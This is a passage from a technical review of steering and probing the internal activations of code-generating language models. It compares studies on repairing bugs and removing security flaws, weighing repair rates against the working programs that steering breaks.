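The same push made the model overlook a bug in one prompt and repair it in another. Templeton and colleagues warn that the repair depended on details of the prompt. These were chosen examples, so they show that the feature influences what Claude writes about errors, but not how often steering repairs a program.

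### The steering rule and its settings

Applying the rule given at the start, $h' = h + \alpha v$, requires choosing the layer, the tokens, the strength $\alpha$ and a control. At an early layer, the model may not have computed anything about correctness yet, and at a late one, few layers remain to process the change.

Strength is hard to compare between studies because the natural size of activations varies. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, deals with this by measuring the push in standard deviations:

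$$h' = h + \alpha \sigma v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $v$. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 in one part of the model and 5 in another, a push of 1 would be two standard deviations in the first part and a fifth of one in the second.

The usual control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. Researchers need this control because almost any disturbance changes some programs, and a few wrong ones will become correct by chance. They also have to count the correct programs that steering breaks, and choose the steering strength on tasks outside the final test.

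### Eleven programs fixed, seventeen broken

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the repairs and the damage caused by steering. They had Gemma 2 2B write one program for each problem in MBPP, always choosing the most probable next token. They used half the problems to find features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for testing.

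They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and split it with ready-made sparse autoencoders. They then looked for two kinds of feature. For predicting, they wanted features whose average strength differed most between problems the model solved and problems it failed, relative to the noise. For steering, they wanted features that act like a switch, and scored each one by

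$$s = \text{share of correct cases where it is active} - \text{share of incorrect cases where it is active}$$

The best steering feature for correct code, at layer 16, scored 0.221. It was active 22 percentage points more often in correct cases than in incorrect ones, so it separates the two only weakly.

Tahimic and Cheng searched for the steering strength that fixed the most wrong programs, without counting the correct programs it broke, and arrived at 29. On the test problems, steering at that strength fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. One repaired function was supposed to count the characters in a string. It had returned zero for every character, but with steering it looped over the string and counted them.

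Judging by the published percentages, steering repaired 11 of 272 wrong programs and broke 17 of 116 correct ones. Pass@1 would therefore have fallen from 29.9% to 28.4%. The experiment gives no sign of a net benefit, but it doesn't prove net harm either, because a difference of six programs could easily be chance.

The control was a feature from layer 1 that did not distinguish correct from incorrect cases. Because it comes from a different layer, it is a weaker test than a random vector at layer 16 would be. In a separate experiment, Tahimic and Cheng edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write along a chosen direction. Removing the control feature this way fixed 5.5% of the wrong programs, more than steering toward "correct" did, even though the feature was unrelated to correctness.

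Removing the correct-steering feature broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for the control. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code. But the damaged outputs were often comments or empty strings, so the feature may be needed for writing any program, right or wrong. That would also fit with how the feature directly affects the output, mainly by making spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely.

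In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, pushing activations with the same feature and strength fixed 2.93% of the wrong programs, so the effect was still present after instruction tuning but weaker.

### When would steering pay off?

Since steering fixes some programs and breaks others, its net effect depends on how many were correct to begin with. If $p$ is pass@1 without steering, steering every program changes pass@1 by

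$$(1-p) \times 0.0404 - p \times 0.1466$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below about 21.6%. If the same rates of repair and damage apply, a model that solves 10% of its tasks would gain 2.2 percentage points, and one that solves half would lose 5.3.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when a separate feature predicts an error. Suppose such a gate fires on a share $g_w$ of the wrong programs and $g_r$ of the right ones, and that programs in either group respond to steering equally whether or not the gate fires. Steering then helps only if

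$$\frac{g_w}{g_r} > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.1466}{0.0404}$$

At a pass@1 of 30%, the gate must fire on wrong programs at least 1.56 times as often as on right ones. The ratio rises to 3.6 at 50% and 14.5 at 80%, so a better model needs a far more selective gate. The assumption of equal response may also be optimistic, because a gate that fires most readily on badly broken programs would select ones that steering is unlikely to fix.

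The error-predicting feature had an F1 score of 0.821, slightly below the 0.824 that would come from labeling every program incorrect, since about 70% of them failed. Its recall was 0.985 and its precision was 0.703. The published figures imply that it flagged about 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. If it were used to decide when to steer, it would trigger steering on incorrect programs only 1.01 times as often as on correct ones, and nearly all the damage would remain.

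Moving the threshold would help only slightly. The feature's AUC was about 0.6, so if its scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average net gain from the best threshold would be about 0.25 programs out of 388. Even a perfect gate would add only the 11 repairs, bringing pass@1 to 32.7%.

The high share of failures may also explain two other findings. Tahimic and Cheng found that error detection improved to an F1 of 0.986 when they made the model's sampling more random. Very random sampling produces a lot of broken code, and if 97% of the programs failed, always answering "incorrect" would score the same. They also conclude that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness, because the best feature for predicting correct code had an F1 of only 0.504. However, that feature's AUC was also about 0.6, and correct programs were rarer, which makes a high F1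 harder to reach. Always answering "correct" would give an F1 of 0.460.

### Conflicting results on the same benchmark

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) reports much better results. It covers two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B, on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Adding a correctness direction to the residual stream increased pass@1 by as much as 15.6% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one. Subtracting it lowered performance by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

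The abstract gives no starting rates, so these could be percentage points or relative gains. From a starting pass@1 of 60%, for example, a 15.6% increase would mean 75.6% if it is in percentage points and 69.4% if it is relative. Even if steering broke nothing, it would have to repair 39% of the failures to reach the higher figure and 23% to reach the lower one. Both rates are several times the repair rate for Gemma. "As much as" also suggests that the figure comes from the best of several settings, which would overstate the gain if the steering strength was tuned on the test problems. The abstract does not mention random vectors or report how many programs steering broke.

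Miglani and colleagues got a different result on MBPP+ with DiffuCoder-7B, the diffusion model whose activations had ranked its own attempts well. In the initial experiment, pass@1 was 0.433 without steering and averaged 0.429 with ten random vectors of the same length. Pushing toward "pass" lowered it to 0.388, and toward "fail" to 0.298.

They then compared 11 conditions on 30 tasks, with a push equal to 40% of the average length of the hidden states. In some conditions, they pushed only at positions DiffuCoder had not yet filled in. They also tried a direction trained to make the reference solutions more probable. The table shows nine of the 11 conditions.

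| Push | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward "pass", all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Toward "fail", all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Toward "pass", blank positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Toward "fail", blank positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random vector, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Random vector, blank positions only | 16 | 25 |
| Trained direction, all positions | 5 | 9 |
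| Trained direction, reversed | 15 | 27 |

A random push of the same size did little harm, so size alone doesn't explain the damage from pushing toward "fail". The direction does influence the code, but pushing along it breaks programs more readily than it repairs them. The losses under subtraction in the ICML result are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, since any single mistake can break a working program, which is easier than finding the right change to fix a broken one.

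The two studies' results can't both hold for steering in general. The studies used different kinds of model, and 30 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain, but a gain of 15 percentage points would have meant four or five more passing programs. A repeat on Qwen2.5-Coder that sets the steering strength in advance, adds random vectors for comparison and counts how many working programs steering breaks would largely resolve the conflict.

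### Pulling hardware code toward the average

The most detailed positive result is for hardware code. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steered models that write register-transfer-level code, which describes how a chip moves and transforms data on each clock cycle. They tested the designs by simulation.

They worked with attention heads, the separate units within an attention block that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. To find the relevant heads, they measured how much each head's attention pattern differed between a correct and an incorrect design for the same task. They then subtracted the difference between its patterns on two correct designs written in different ways. A head scores highly if it responds more to errors than to style, which is a sensible precaution because many probes pick up style as well as errors.

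Their push isn't a fixed vector. They found the main axes of variation in the outputs of the chosen heads and projected everything onto those axes. At each token, they moved the heads' current output part of the way toward the average for correct designs:

$$X' = X + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{correct}} - X_{\text{projected}})$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.3, an output moves 30% of the remaining distance to the average along those axes. An output already at the average stays there, whereas a fixed vector would push it past.

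The table compares pass@1 with no steering, with inference-time intervention (an older method that adds a fixed mean-difference vector to selected attention heads), and with the new method. VerilogEval and CVDP are hardware design benchmarks, and CodeV is a model already fine-tuned for hardware design code.

| Model and benchmark | No steering | Fixed vectors | CASS-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, VerilogEval | 18.2% | 24.3% | 28.8% |
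| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, VerilogEval | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, CVDP | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, CVDP | 10.2% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| CodeV, CVDP | 5.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |

On VerilogEval, CodeLlama gained 10.6 percentage points and Qwen gained 11.6, and even the fixed vectors raised scores by 6 to 8 points. The CVDP figures are consistent with a set of 78 problems, so Qwen's gain would be five problems and CodeLlama's only one.

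Part of the improvement seems to come from solving the same tasks more consistently. When Qwen had ten attempts per VerilogEval task, steering raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 50.6% to 56.4%, half the gain with one attempt. A single steered attempt solved 48.7% of tasks, close to the 50.6% that a perfect selector could reach by choosing among ten unsteered attempts.

Akyash and colleagues also switched off the chosen heads, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of random heads. This shows that the model needs those heads to write working designs, but not that pushing them toward "correct" is what helps. Experiments on security flaws also suggest that the heads that predict an outcome can differ from those that influence it. A more direct test would push the same heads toward their average activations for incorrect designs, or toward a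 random point at the same distance.

That test would be especially useful because of how Akyash and colleagues chose the axes. For both the correct and the incorrect designs, they subtracted the group's average from each design before looking for the main axes. This removes the average difference between the groups, so the axes may carry little information about correctness. The method may work partly by keeping the model close to typical, well-formed hardware code.

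They also used VerilogEval itself to test how many heads to steer, and the main comparison uses a number at or near the best one. They do not explain why they set the strength to 0.3 or report how many working designs steering broke. Since pass@1 rose, steering must have repaired more designs than it broke on these benchmarks, but a gate might have raised pass@1 further.

### Why a direction can predict success without causing it

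Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single verdict of correct or incorrect is too coarse to repair code, because failing programs need different changes. One needs a different loop condition, another an added update and a third a new algorithm.

A two-dimensional example shows how much success at prediction can differ from success at repair. Suppose all the correct programs have the hidden state (2, 2), and a program works if its state is within 1 of that point. Half of the wrong programs have a bad loop condition and are at (0, 2). The rest are missing an update and are at (2, 0).

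The wrong programs average (1, 1), so the correctness direction is $v$ = (2, 2) − (1, 1) = (1, 1). Correct programs score 2 + 2 = 4 on it and wrong ones score 2, so it separates them with an AUC of 1. Adding $v$ moves the wrong programs to (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both now score 4, like a correct program, but neither is repaired, because both are still 1.41 away from (2, 2) and no other strength brings them closer. Adding $v$ also breaks every correct program by moving it to (3, 3), which is 1.41 away from (2, 2) as well.

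The programs with a bad loop condition needed a shift of (2, 0), and those missing an update needed (0, 2). Moving each state toward the correct average, as CASS-RTL does, would repair both groups in this example if the strength were above 0.5. But in a real model, correct programs for different tasks have different states, so the average is not the right target for any particular program.

A direction can also predict success because it reflects a result of the model's work. For example, if the model becomes more certain after finding a good algorithm, its certainty will predict whether the program passes, but raising that certainty will not supply the algorithm. Even when a direction helps produce the code, the model may use it for several functions, so pushing activations along it also disturbs its other functions.

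### A test on medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined this last possibility using medical exam questions rather than code. Liu tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,273 multiple-choice questions and focused on errors that ought to be fixable, where the model had answered the question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got it wrong this time.

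A probe could partly distinguish these errors from other errors, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common answer. Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 steering settings, which varied the direction, strength, layer and number of layers. None reliably raised the model's accuracy.

The most harmful push used what the directions for different kinds of error had in common, which amounts to a general direction from wrong to right. Adding it for every question cut accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The pushes were strong enough to change many answers, between 38% and 56% in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. Too many of these changes were for the worse, and the answers drifted toward one option.

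To check whether the steering code worked, Liu applied it to refusal, a behaviour that other researchers had already steered. On 50 borderline requests, a push toward refusing raised refusals from four to as many as nine. In another test, Liu erased the error direction from the hidden states, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu suggests that the error direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer the question, but notes that the direction may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

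Liu supports the overlap explanation by measuring how much of each direction remains after removing what it shares with the other error directions. The result was 12% for the fixable errors and 99.9% for refusal. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because refusal has little to do with medical errors and would score near 100% whether or not it could be steered.

Gating helped only by preventing harm. On 300 questions, constant steering lowered the score by 8.0 points, while steering only when a probe gave the answer a low chance of being correct cut the loss to about zero in the best versions. The gate had the same problem as the error feature in Gemma. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, and it classified 93% of mid-answer tokens as more likely wrong than right, so the gate triggered steering almost constantly.

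Liu got better results by training a small neural network to change each hidden state according to its content. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. The edits corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. The improvement suggests that the limitation lies partly in adding the same vector every time.

Reading the activations without changing them worked better than any fixed push. Withholding the 40% of answers that a correctness probe scored lowest gave 72.3% accuracy on the rest, a gain of 5.5 points. Using the probe to choose the best of ten answers raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The probe was weak, with an AUC of 0.61 on the test questions, but both uses only need the direction to predict correctness, not to affect it.

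### Does coherent geometry make a direction steerable?

Supporters of steering can reply that these attempts failed because they used poor directions. The ICML study argues that a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs can be expected to steer the model only if it is also geometrically coherent.

There is some support for this outside code. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B on 617 others. The learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to it. It also beat the controls by at least 4 points in five other models. This is good evidence that correctness directions can influence answers, and the code studies mostly lack such controls. But steering a model on a question may only require favouring one answer over another, while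 a program needs many correct choices in a row.

The strongest evidence against the reply comes from arithmetic. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle. The model combines six given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target, and it can undo a step. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, undo that, and then find 10 × 50 − 75.

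A program can check at every step of the puzzle whether the target is still reachable, so every step can be labeled exactly. The researchers could therefore look for two kinds of correctness, whether the current position can still succeed and whether the final answer will be right. They built directions from probes, from mean differences, and by optimizing a vector to make correct answers more likely. Because the model is small, they could do this for every attention head and layer, and at many points in the solution.

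Probes predicted the final answer better as the solution progressed, reaching an AUC of about 0.94. In attention heads, directions fitted at consecutive steps pointed nearly the same way, especially for mean differences. But none of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning, not even the vectors optimized to do so.

So a direction can be accurate and stable and still fail to steer, which means its geometry alone can't show that a push will work. This is compatible with the ICML study, which treats coherence as a requirement for steering in addition to accuracy, and may measure coherence differently. Results from such a tiny model may not carry over to large ones. A direction with no effect in one model could also gain one through further training, as happened in a later experiment with probe rewards.

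### Narrower targets

Steering code models works more reliably when it only has to settle one choice. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) used mean-difference vectors to change which programming language or library a model chose. Across three models and five pairs of options, the vectors substantially shifted the choice when the prompt was neutral, and sometimes overrode an explicit instruction. However, stronger steering could reduce output quality. A language model judged whether the code used the intended option, but this does not measure whether the code was correct.

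Some errors are narrow enough for the same approach to work. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) studied models that fill in missing type annotations, which state whether a variable holds a number, a string or something else. Superficial edits such as renaming variables can lead a model to predict the wrong type, and steering restored correct predictions. In this task, the mistake is always of the same kind and in a known place. Repairing ordinary programs this way would require a direction for each kind of bug and a way to find which bug a program has, and a probe trained only on whether programs pass or fail provides neither.

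## Can steering remove security flaws without breaking the program?

Steering has removed some kinds of security flaw while leaving most programs working, and it has done this better than it has repaired ordinary bugs. It works best on flaws that depend on a single choice, such as which function to call. All the steering experiments used models with at most 16 billion parameters, and only one study tested flaw types that the researchers had left out when fitting the steering direction.

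### Code that works and is still unsafe

A program can pass functional tests, which check that it does what the user wants, and still have a security flaw that lets someone else make it do something the user does not want. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially prepared archive write files outside its folder. The importer passes any test that uses ordinary archives, so a probe trained on those test results would learn to classify it as correct.

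In one benchmark, six frontier coding agents attempted 450 tasks based on 150 real flaws, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6–91.3% of tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on 25.1%. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

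Models often have the knowledge needed to avoid security flaws. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, describes a model that could explain output encoding, which stops a browser from running a user's text as code, but did not apply it where the program needed it. Steering might help if the knowledge is present in the model but has too little influence on the code. To find a security direction, researchers compare safe code with vulnerable code, instead of comparing code that passed its tests with code that failed.

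### Heads that predict safety and heads that affect it

The most detailed study is from August 2026. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each prompt for a set of Python tasks. They labelled the answers with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. This produced 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs, covering five types of flaw:

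- path traversal, where a file name supplied by a user leads outside the intended folder
- cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a script that a user submitted
- code injection, where the program executes a user's text as code
- improper certificate validation, where the program does not properly check which server it is talking to
- unsafe deserialization, where loading stored data can run code hidden in it

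In 4,260 pairs, both programs came from the same ordinary prompt. In the other 5,082, the vulnerable program came from a prompt that asked for insecure code. Yan and Yao used only the same-prompt pairs to train their probes and build their safety vectors, so differences in prompt or author could not indicate which program was safe.

Probes on the residual stream told safe from vulnerable code with 71–87% accuracy at the best layer. Yan and Yao also trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. To find out which heads affect the code, they switched heads off one at a time by setting their output to zero. They then measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed:

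$$\Delta = \left[\ell_{\text{off}}(\text{safe}) - \ell_{\text{off}}(\text{vulnerable})\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{on}}(\text{safe}) - \ell_{\text{on}}(\text{vulnerable})\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability of a program's tokens, with the head on or off. Suppose that with the head on, the safe program scores −0.50 and the vulnerable one −0.55, so the safe program leads by 0.05. With the head off, they score −0.56 and −0.54, so the safe program trails by 0.02. $\Delta$ is then −0.07, which means this head shifts the model towards safe code.

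Yan and Yao switched off only the 256 heads whose probes best predicted safety. Among these heads, probe accuracy gave no useful guide to how much a head affected safety. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was at most 0.072 in size for any flaw type. The most influential head ranked between about 65th and 250th for prediction. But testing only heads with high probe accuracy can weaken the correlation.

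The choice of heads also mattered for steering. Averaged over the five flaw types, adding a mean-difference vector at the most influential heads reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 20.8 percentage points, compared with only 8.8 points at the heads with the best probes.

### Adding a second vector for correctness

Steering with a safety vector alone often damaged the code. For code injection flaws, it cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 25.5% to 9.8%.

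Yan and Yao's solution, DuoSteer, adds a correctness vector as well. They built it from about 400 pairs per flaw type in which both programs were safe but only one was correct, so the difference should contain little about safety. The output $z$ of an attention head becomes

$$z' = z + \alpha_s \frac{v_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma} + \alpha_c \frac{v_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the two strengths. Each vector goes only to the heads with the most influence on its own property. Most of the chosen heads therefore receive one vector, and a few receive both.

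| Flaw type | Vulnerable, no steering | Vulnerable, DuoSteer | Correct, no steering | Correct, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

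Yan and Yao report that steering reduced vulnerabilities by an average of 26.9% and improved correctness by 7.5%. Both figures are percentage points, and the results in the table average 26.1 for vulnerabilities. Nearly all of that reduction comes from two flaw types. Across 51 test tasks for each, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 28 to 2 for cross-site scripting and from 33 to 0 for unsafe deserialization.

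To summarize the trade-off, Yan and Yao multiply the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. The product equals the share that are both only if safety and correctness are independent. Even without that assumption, the share that are both must have risen for cross-site scripting. Only 45.1% of programs were safe before steering, so at most 45.1% could have been both, and at least 78.4% must have been both afterwards. The same reasoning confirms a gain for certificate validation and unsafe deserialization, but not for path traversal or code injection.

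The kind of repair may explain the difference. In 71% of the unsafe deserialization pairs, the safe program replaced a dangerous function with a safer one, while 64% of the path traversal pairs showed no single clear pattern. This fits the earlier evidence that steering works better when only one choice has to change, although five flaw types are too few to establish a rule.

The usual alternatives had serious side effects. A prompt listing pitfalls to avoid reduced unsafe deserialization to 11.8%, but correctness fell from 58.8% to 15.7%. Fine-tuning Llama on 5,000 safe and correct programs raised the rate of cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 70.6%. Steering with a single vector for "safe and correct" also did worse than DuoSteer on the combined score for every flaw type, and at high strengths it made the model produce broken or empty output.

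### Do the unit tests agree?

The correctness figures come from GPT-4.1, which was told to ignore security when judging the programs. It agreed with a human rater on 467 of 500 programs. The benchmark had unit tests for three of the flaw types, so Yan and Yao also ran those tests on code from Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The table shows the share of tasks where the code passed every test.

| Flaw type | Llama, no steering | Llama, DuoSteer | Qwen, no steering | Qwen, DuoSteer |
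|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 86.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Code injection | 43.1% | 51.0% | 35.4% | 52.1% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 62.7% | 88.2% | 38.0% | 56.9% |

The tests and the GPT-4.1 judge showed the same direction for every tested change, but the size sometimes differed. For unsafe deserialization in Llama, correctness rose by 25.5 points in the tests and 35.3 points in the judge's scores. Certificate validation had no tests, and its only benefit was a 19.6-point rise in the judge's correctness score.

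Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths and number of heads using the test tasks, which favours their method. When they chose these settings on separate data, the two large gains remained, but the gain in the combined score for code injection shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9.

The near-perfect result for unsafe deserialization also depends on how the model picks its tokens. In the main experiment, where the model always took the most probable token, DuoSteer raised the combined score from 20.8% to 94.1%. With random sampling, the score rose from about 10% to 39.6%, which is still a large improvement but far from a complete fix.

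CodeQL could also bias the results, because it both labelled the training pairs and scored the steered programs. The vector may partly steer the model away from code that CodeQL flags as unsafe, while leaving flaws that CodeQL misses. Yan and Yao say that random vectors and random heads had no effect, but give no figures.

DuoSteer improved the combined score for all five flaw types in Qwen and reduced the share of vulnerable programs by an average of 12.7 percentage points. It has not been shown to work on unseen flaw types. Each type has its own vectors and heads, so covering a new one would require new pairs and another search for influential heads.

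### Steering only when a probe detects a flaw

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, July 2025) describes an earlier method that also has a separate vector for each flaw type. The method uses a trained probe for each of nine types. At every token, it adds a type's vector only if that type's probe classifies the hidden state as vulnerable. The additions get weaker as the program gets longer, because their effects can accumulate and make the output less coherent.

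Steering raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's security ratio, the share of programs in which CodeQL found none of the main flaws, by as much as 8.9 points, from 76.8% to 85.7%. The version of the method that did this also raised pass@1 on HumanEval by 1.3 points. A different version raised pass@1 the most, by 2.1 points, from 79.9% to 82.0%, and raised the security ratio by 7.5 points.

HumanEval is also a separate set of tasks, so although the result suggests that steering did not harm the model's general coding ability, it does not show that the more secure programs worked. A gain of 2.1 points is only three or four tasks. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen started with higher security ratios, and steering raised those ratios by at most 1.2 points.

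The probes helped protect working code. When Yu and colleagues added the vectors at every token regardless of the probes, the HumanEval score fell from 82.0% to 77.0%, and security also fell. Steering at full strength throughout raised security from 84.3% to 85.8% but lowered the HumanEval score to 69.6%.

The method handles only the flaw types it has probes for, and Yu and colleagues leave unknown types to future research. When they transferred the vectors to a related model, the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 7B, security barely changed (76.8% to 77.1%) and its HumanEval score fell from 69.6% to 65.8%.

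### One direction for many flaws

SCS-Code, from *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, March 2026), uses a single steering vector for all flaw types. To build it, the researchers gave a model the secure and insecure versions of a program, labelled A and B. They appended each letter in turn as the answer and recorded the hidden state at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the secure and insecure answers, over 50 pairs of Python programs.

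They tested six models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks covering 34 flaw types. Each program had to pass both unit tests and a check by two static analyzers, so the last two columns of this table measure whether the same program works and is secure.

| Model | Works, no steering | Works, SCS-Code | Works and secure, no steering | Works and secure, SCS-Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
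| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% | 84.4% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

With steering, every model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure, although the gain for StarCoder2 is within the margin of error. Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that steering is more likely to break programs written by models specialized for code, which fits the results for CodeLlama but not for DeepSeek-Coder.

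On CWEval, a benchmark in five programming languages, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points in the four models tested. In three of them, the share of working programs, secure or not, fell by up to 1.6 points. The vector came only from Python code, so some of its effect carries over to other languages. The evidence on unseen flaw types is weaker, because Wendlinger and colleagues did not deliberately leave any of the benchmark's many flaw types out of the 50 training pairs.

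Steering also combines well with other defences. When Llama 3.1 was tested on CodeGuard+, 52.9% of programs were both working and secure with SCS-Code, compared with 59.2% with a method that restricts decoding using handwritten rules. Using the two together raised the figure to 61.6%.

Only *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests unseen flaw types. It examines cryptographic interfaces, the ready-made functions that programs use for encryption, hashing and random keys. The researchers built 48,000 program pairs in four languages, covering ten kinds of misuse. The programs in each pair differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as a random key instead of a fixed one, or the hash function SHA-256 instead of the broken SHA-1.

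Some repairs change the hidden state much more than others. The largest average change was 14 to 23 times as long as the smallest, so an ordinary mean difference would mostly reflect the largest changes. For example, the differences (20, 0) and (0, 1) average (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely in the direction of the first repair. Rescaling both to length 1 before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5).

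The method, CrypSteer, rescales every difference in this way and then picks the principal component that points from misuse to repair in the most categories. It does not subtract the average before computing the components, so it keeps what the repairs have in common. Each model gets one direction for all languages and kinds of misuse. In the table, "valid" means a program parses or compiles and makes the required calls correctly. The last two columns show the percentage-point gain in programs that are both secure and valid.

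| Model | Secure | Valid | Gain, all misuse types in fitting | Gain, tested type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 5.0 | 4.2 |

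Validity fell slightly in four of the five models. Lu and colleagues did not run functional tests, so the full effect on working code is unknown. Doubling the steering strength reduced the share of programs that were both secure and valid in four models.

When Lu and colleagues left the tested kind of misuse out of the fitting, the direction kept about 68–99% of its gain. This is good evidence that steering can help with a flaw it was not fitted to. But all ten kinds involve choosing a safer cryptographic option, and the researchers had used all ten to choose the layer and set the steering strength. The result may not extend to a very different flaw such as path traversal.

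The shared direction also produced more programs that were both secure and valid than separate directions for each language and kind of misuse did, though only barely for DeepSeek-Coder. Lu and colleagues suggest that combining many repairs reduces the influence of the surrounding code. If so, a shared direction would suit closely related flaws, but unrelated flaws can respond differently to steering, as DuoSteer's uneven results show.

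### Flaws that a reviewer's written answer misses

Users of closed coding agents cannot steer them, but they can run an open model as a reviewer and read its activations while it processes the agent's code. In the ICML workshop paper *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested this idea with five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters.

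Wiryadi trained one linear probe per model on Python functions from before and after security fixes for four flaw types. The main test used 147 real, publicly disclosed flaws of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable function as riskier than its fix in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A related test on flaw types in the training data gave 64–80%.

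The models' written answers were much less useful. When asked whether each function contained a vulnerability, a model gave the same answer for the vulnerable function and its fixed version in 72–97% of cases. It answered "yes" for the vulnerable function and "no" for the fixed version in only 1–13%.

Much of this gap comes from reducing the answer to a single word. The probability the model assigned to "YES" usually differed between the two functions, even when its written answer was the same for both. After step-by-step reasoning, this probability ranked the pair correctly in 45–58% of cases. The probe did better for every model, but its advantage over that model's best prompting method was statistically significant for only one of the five.

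In practice, a reviewer also has a harder task because it sees one function without the fixed version beside it. It would need a cut-off that separates safe from vulnerable code across unrelated functions, and Wiryadi has not yet tested one on new flaw types. Fixes often add checks that make the code longer, so length could also explain part of the result, and the study does not report how well length alone would do. In preliminary runs on flaw types found mostly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance. For now, the scores could at most help people decide which Python changes to inspect first, and a low score would not justify skipping inspection.

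## Can it tell the model when to revise its own answer?

A low score can trigger another attempt by the model instead of alerting a human reviewer. On maths problems, revising only the low-scoring answers has raised accuracy, while revising every answer lowered it. For code, a failing test is a stronger alternative because it can also trigger a revision and shows what went wrong.

Repairing a program takes three steps: noticing that it is wrong, finding the faulty part and fixing it. An internal signal helps most directly with noticing, and the model still has to produce the fix. Such signals have been poor at finding the fault, at least in maths, where probes located the failing step no better than a rule based on length.

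### Why revising everything can hurt

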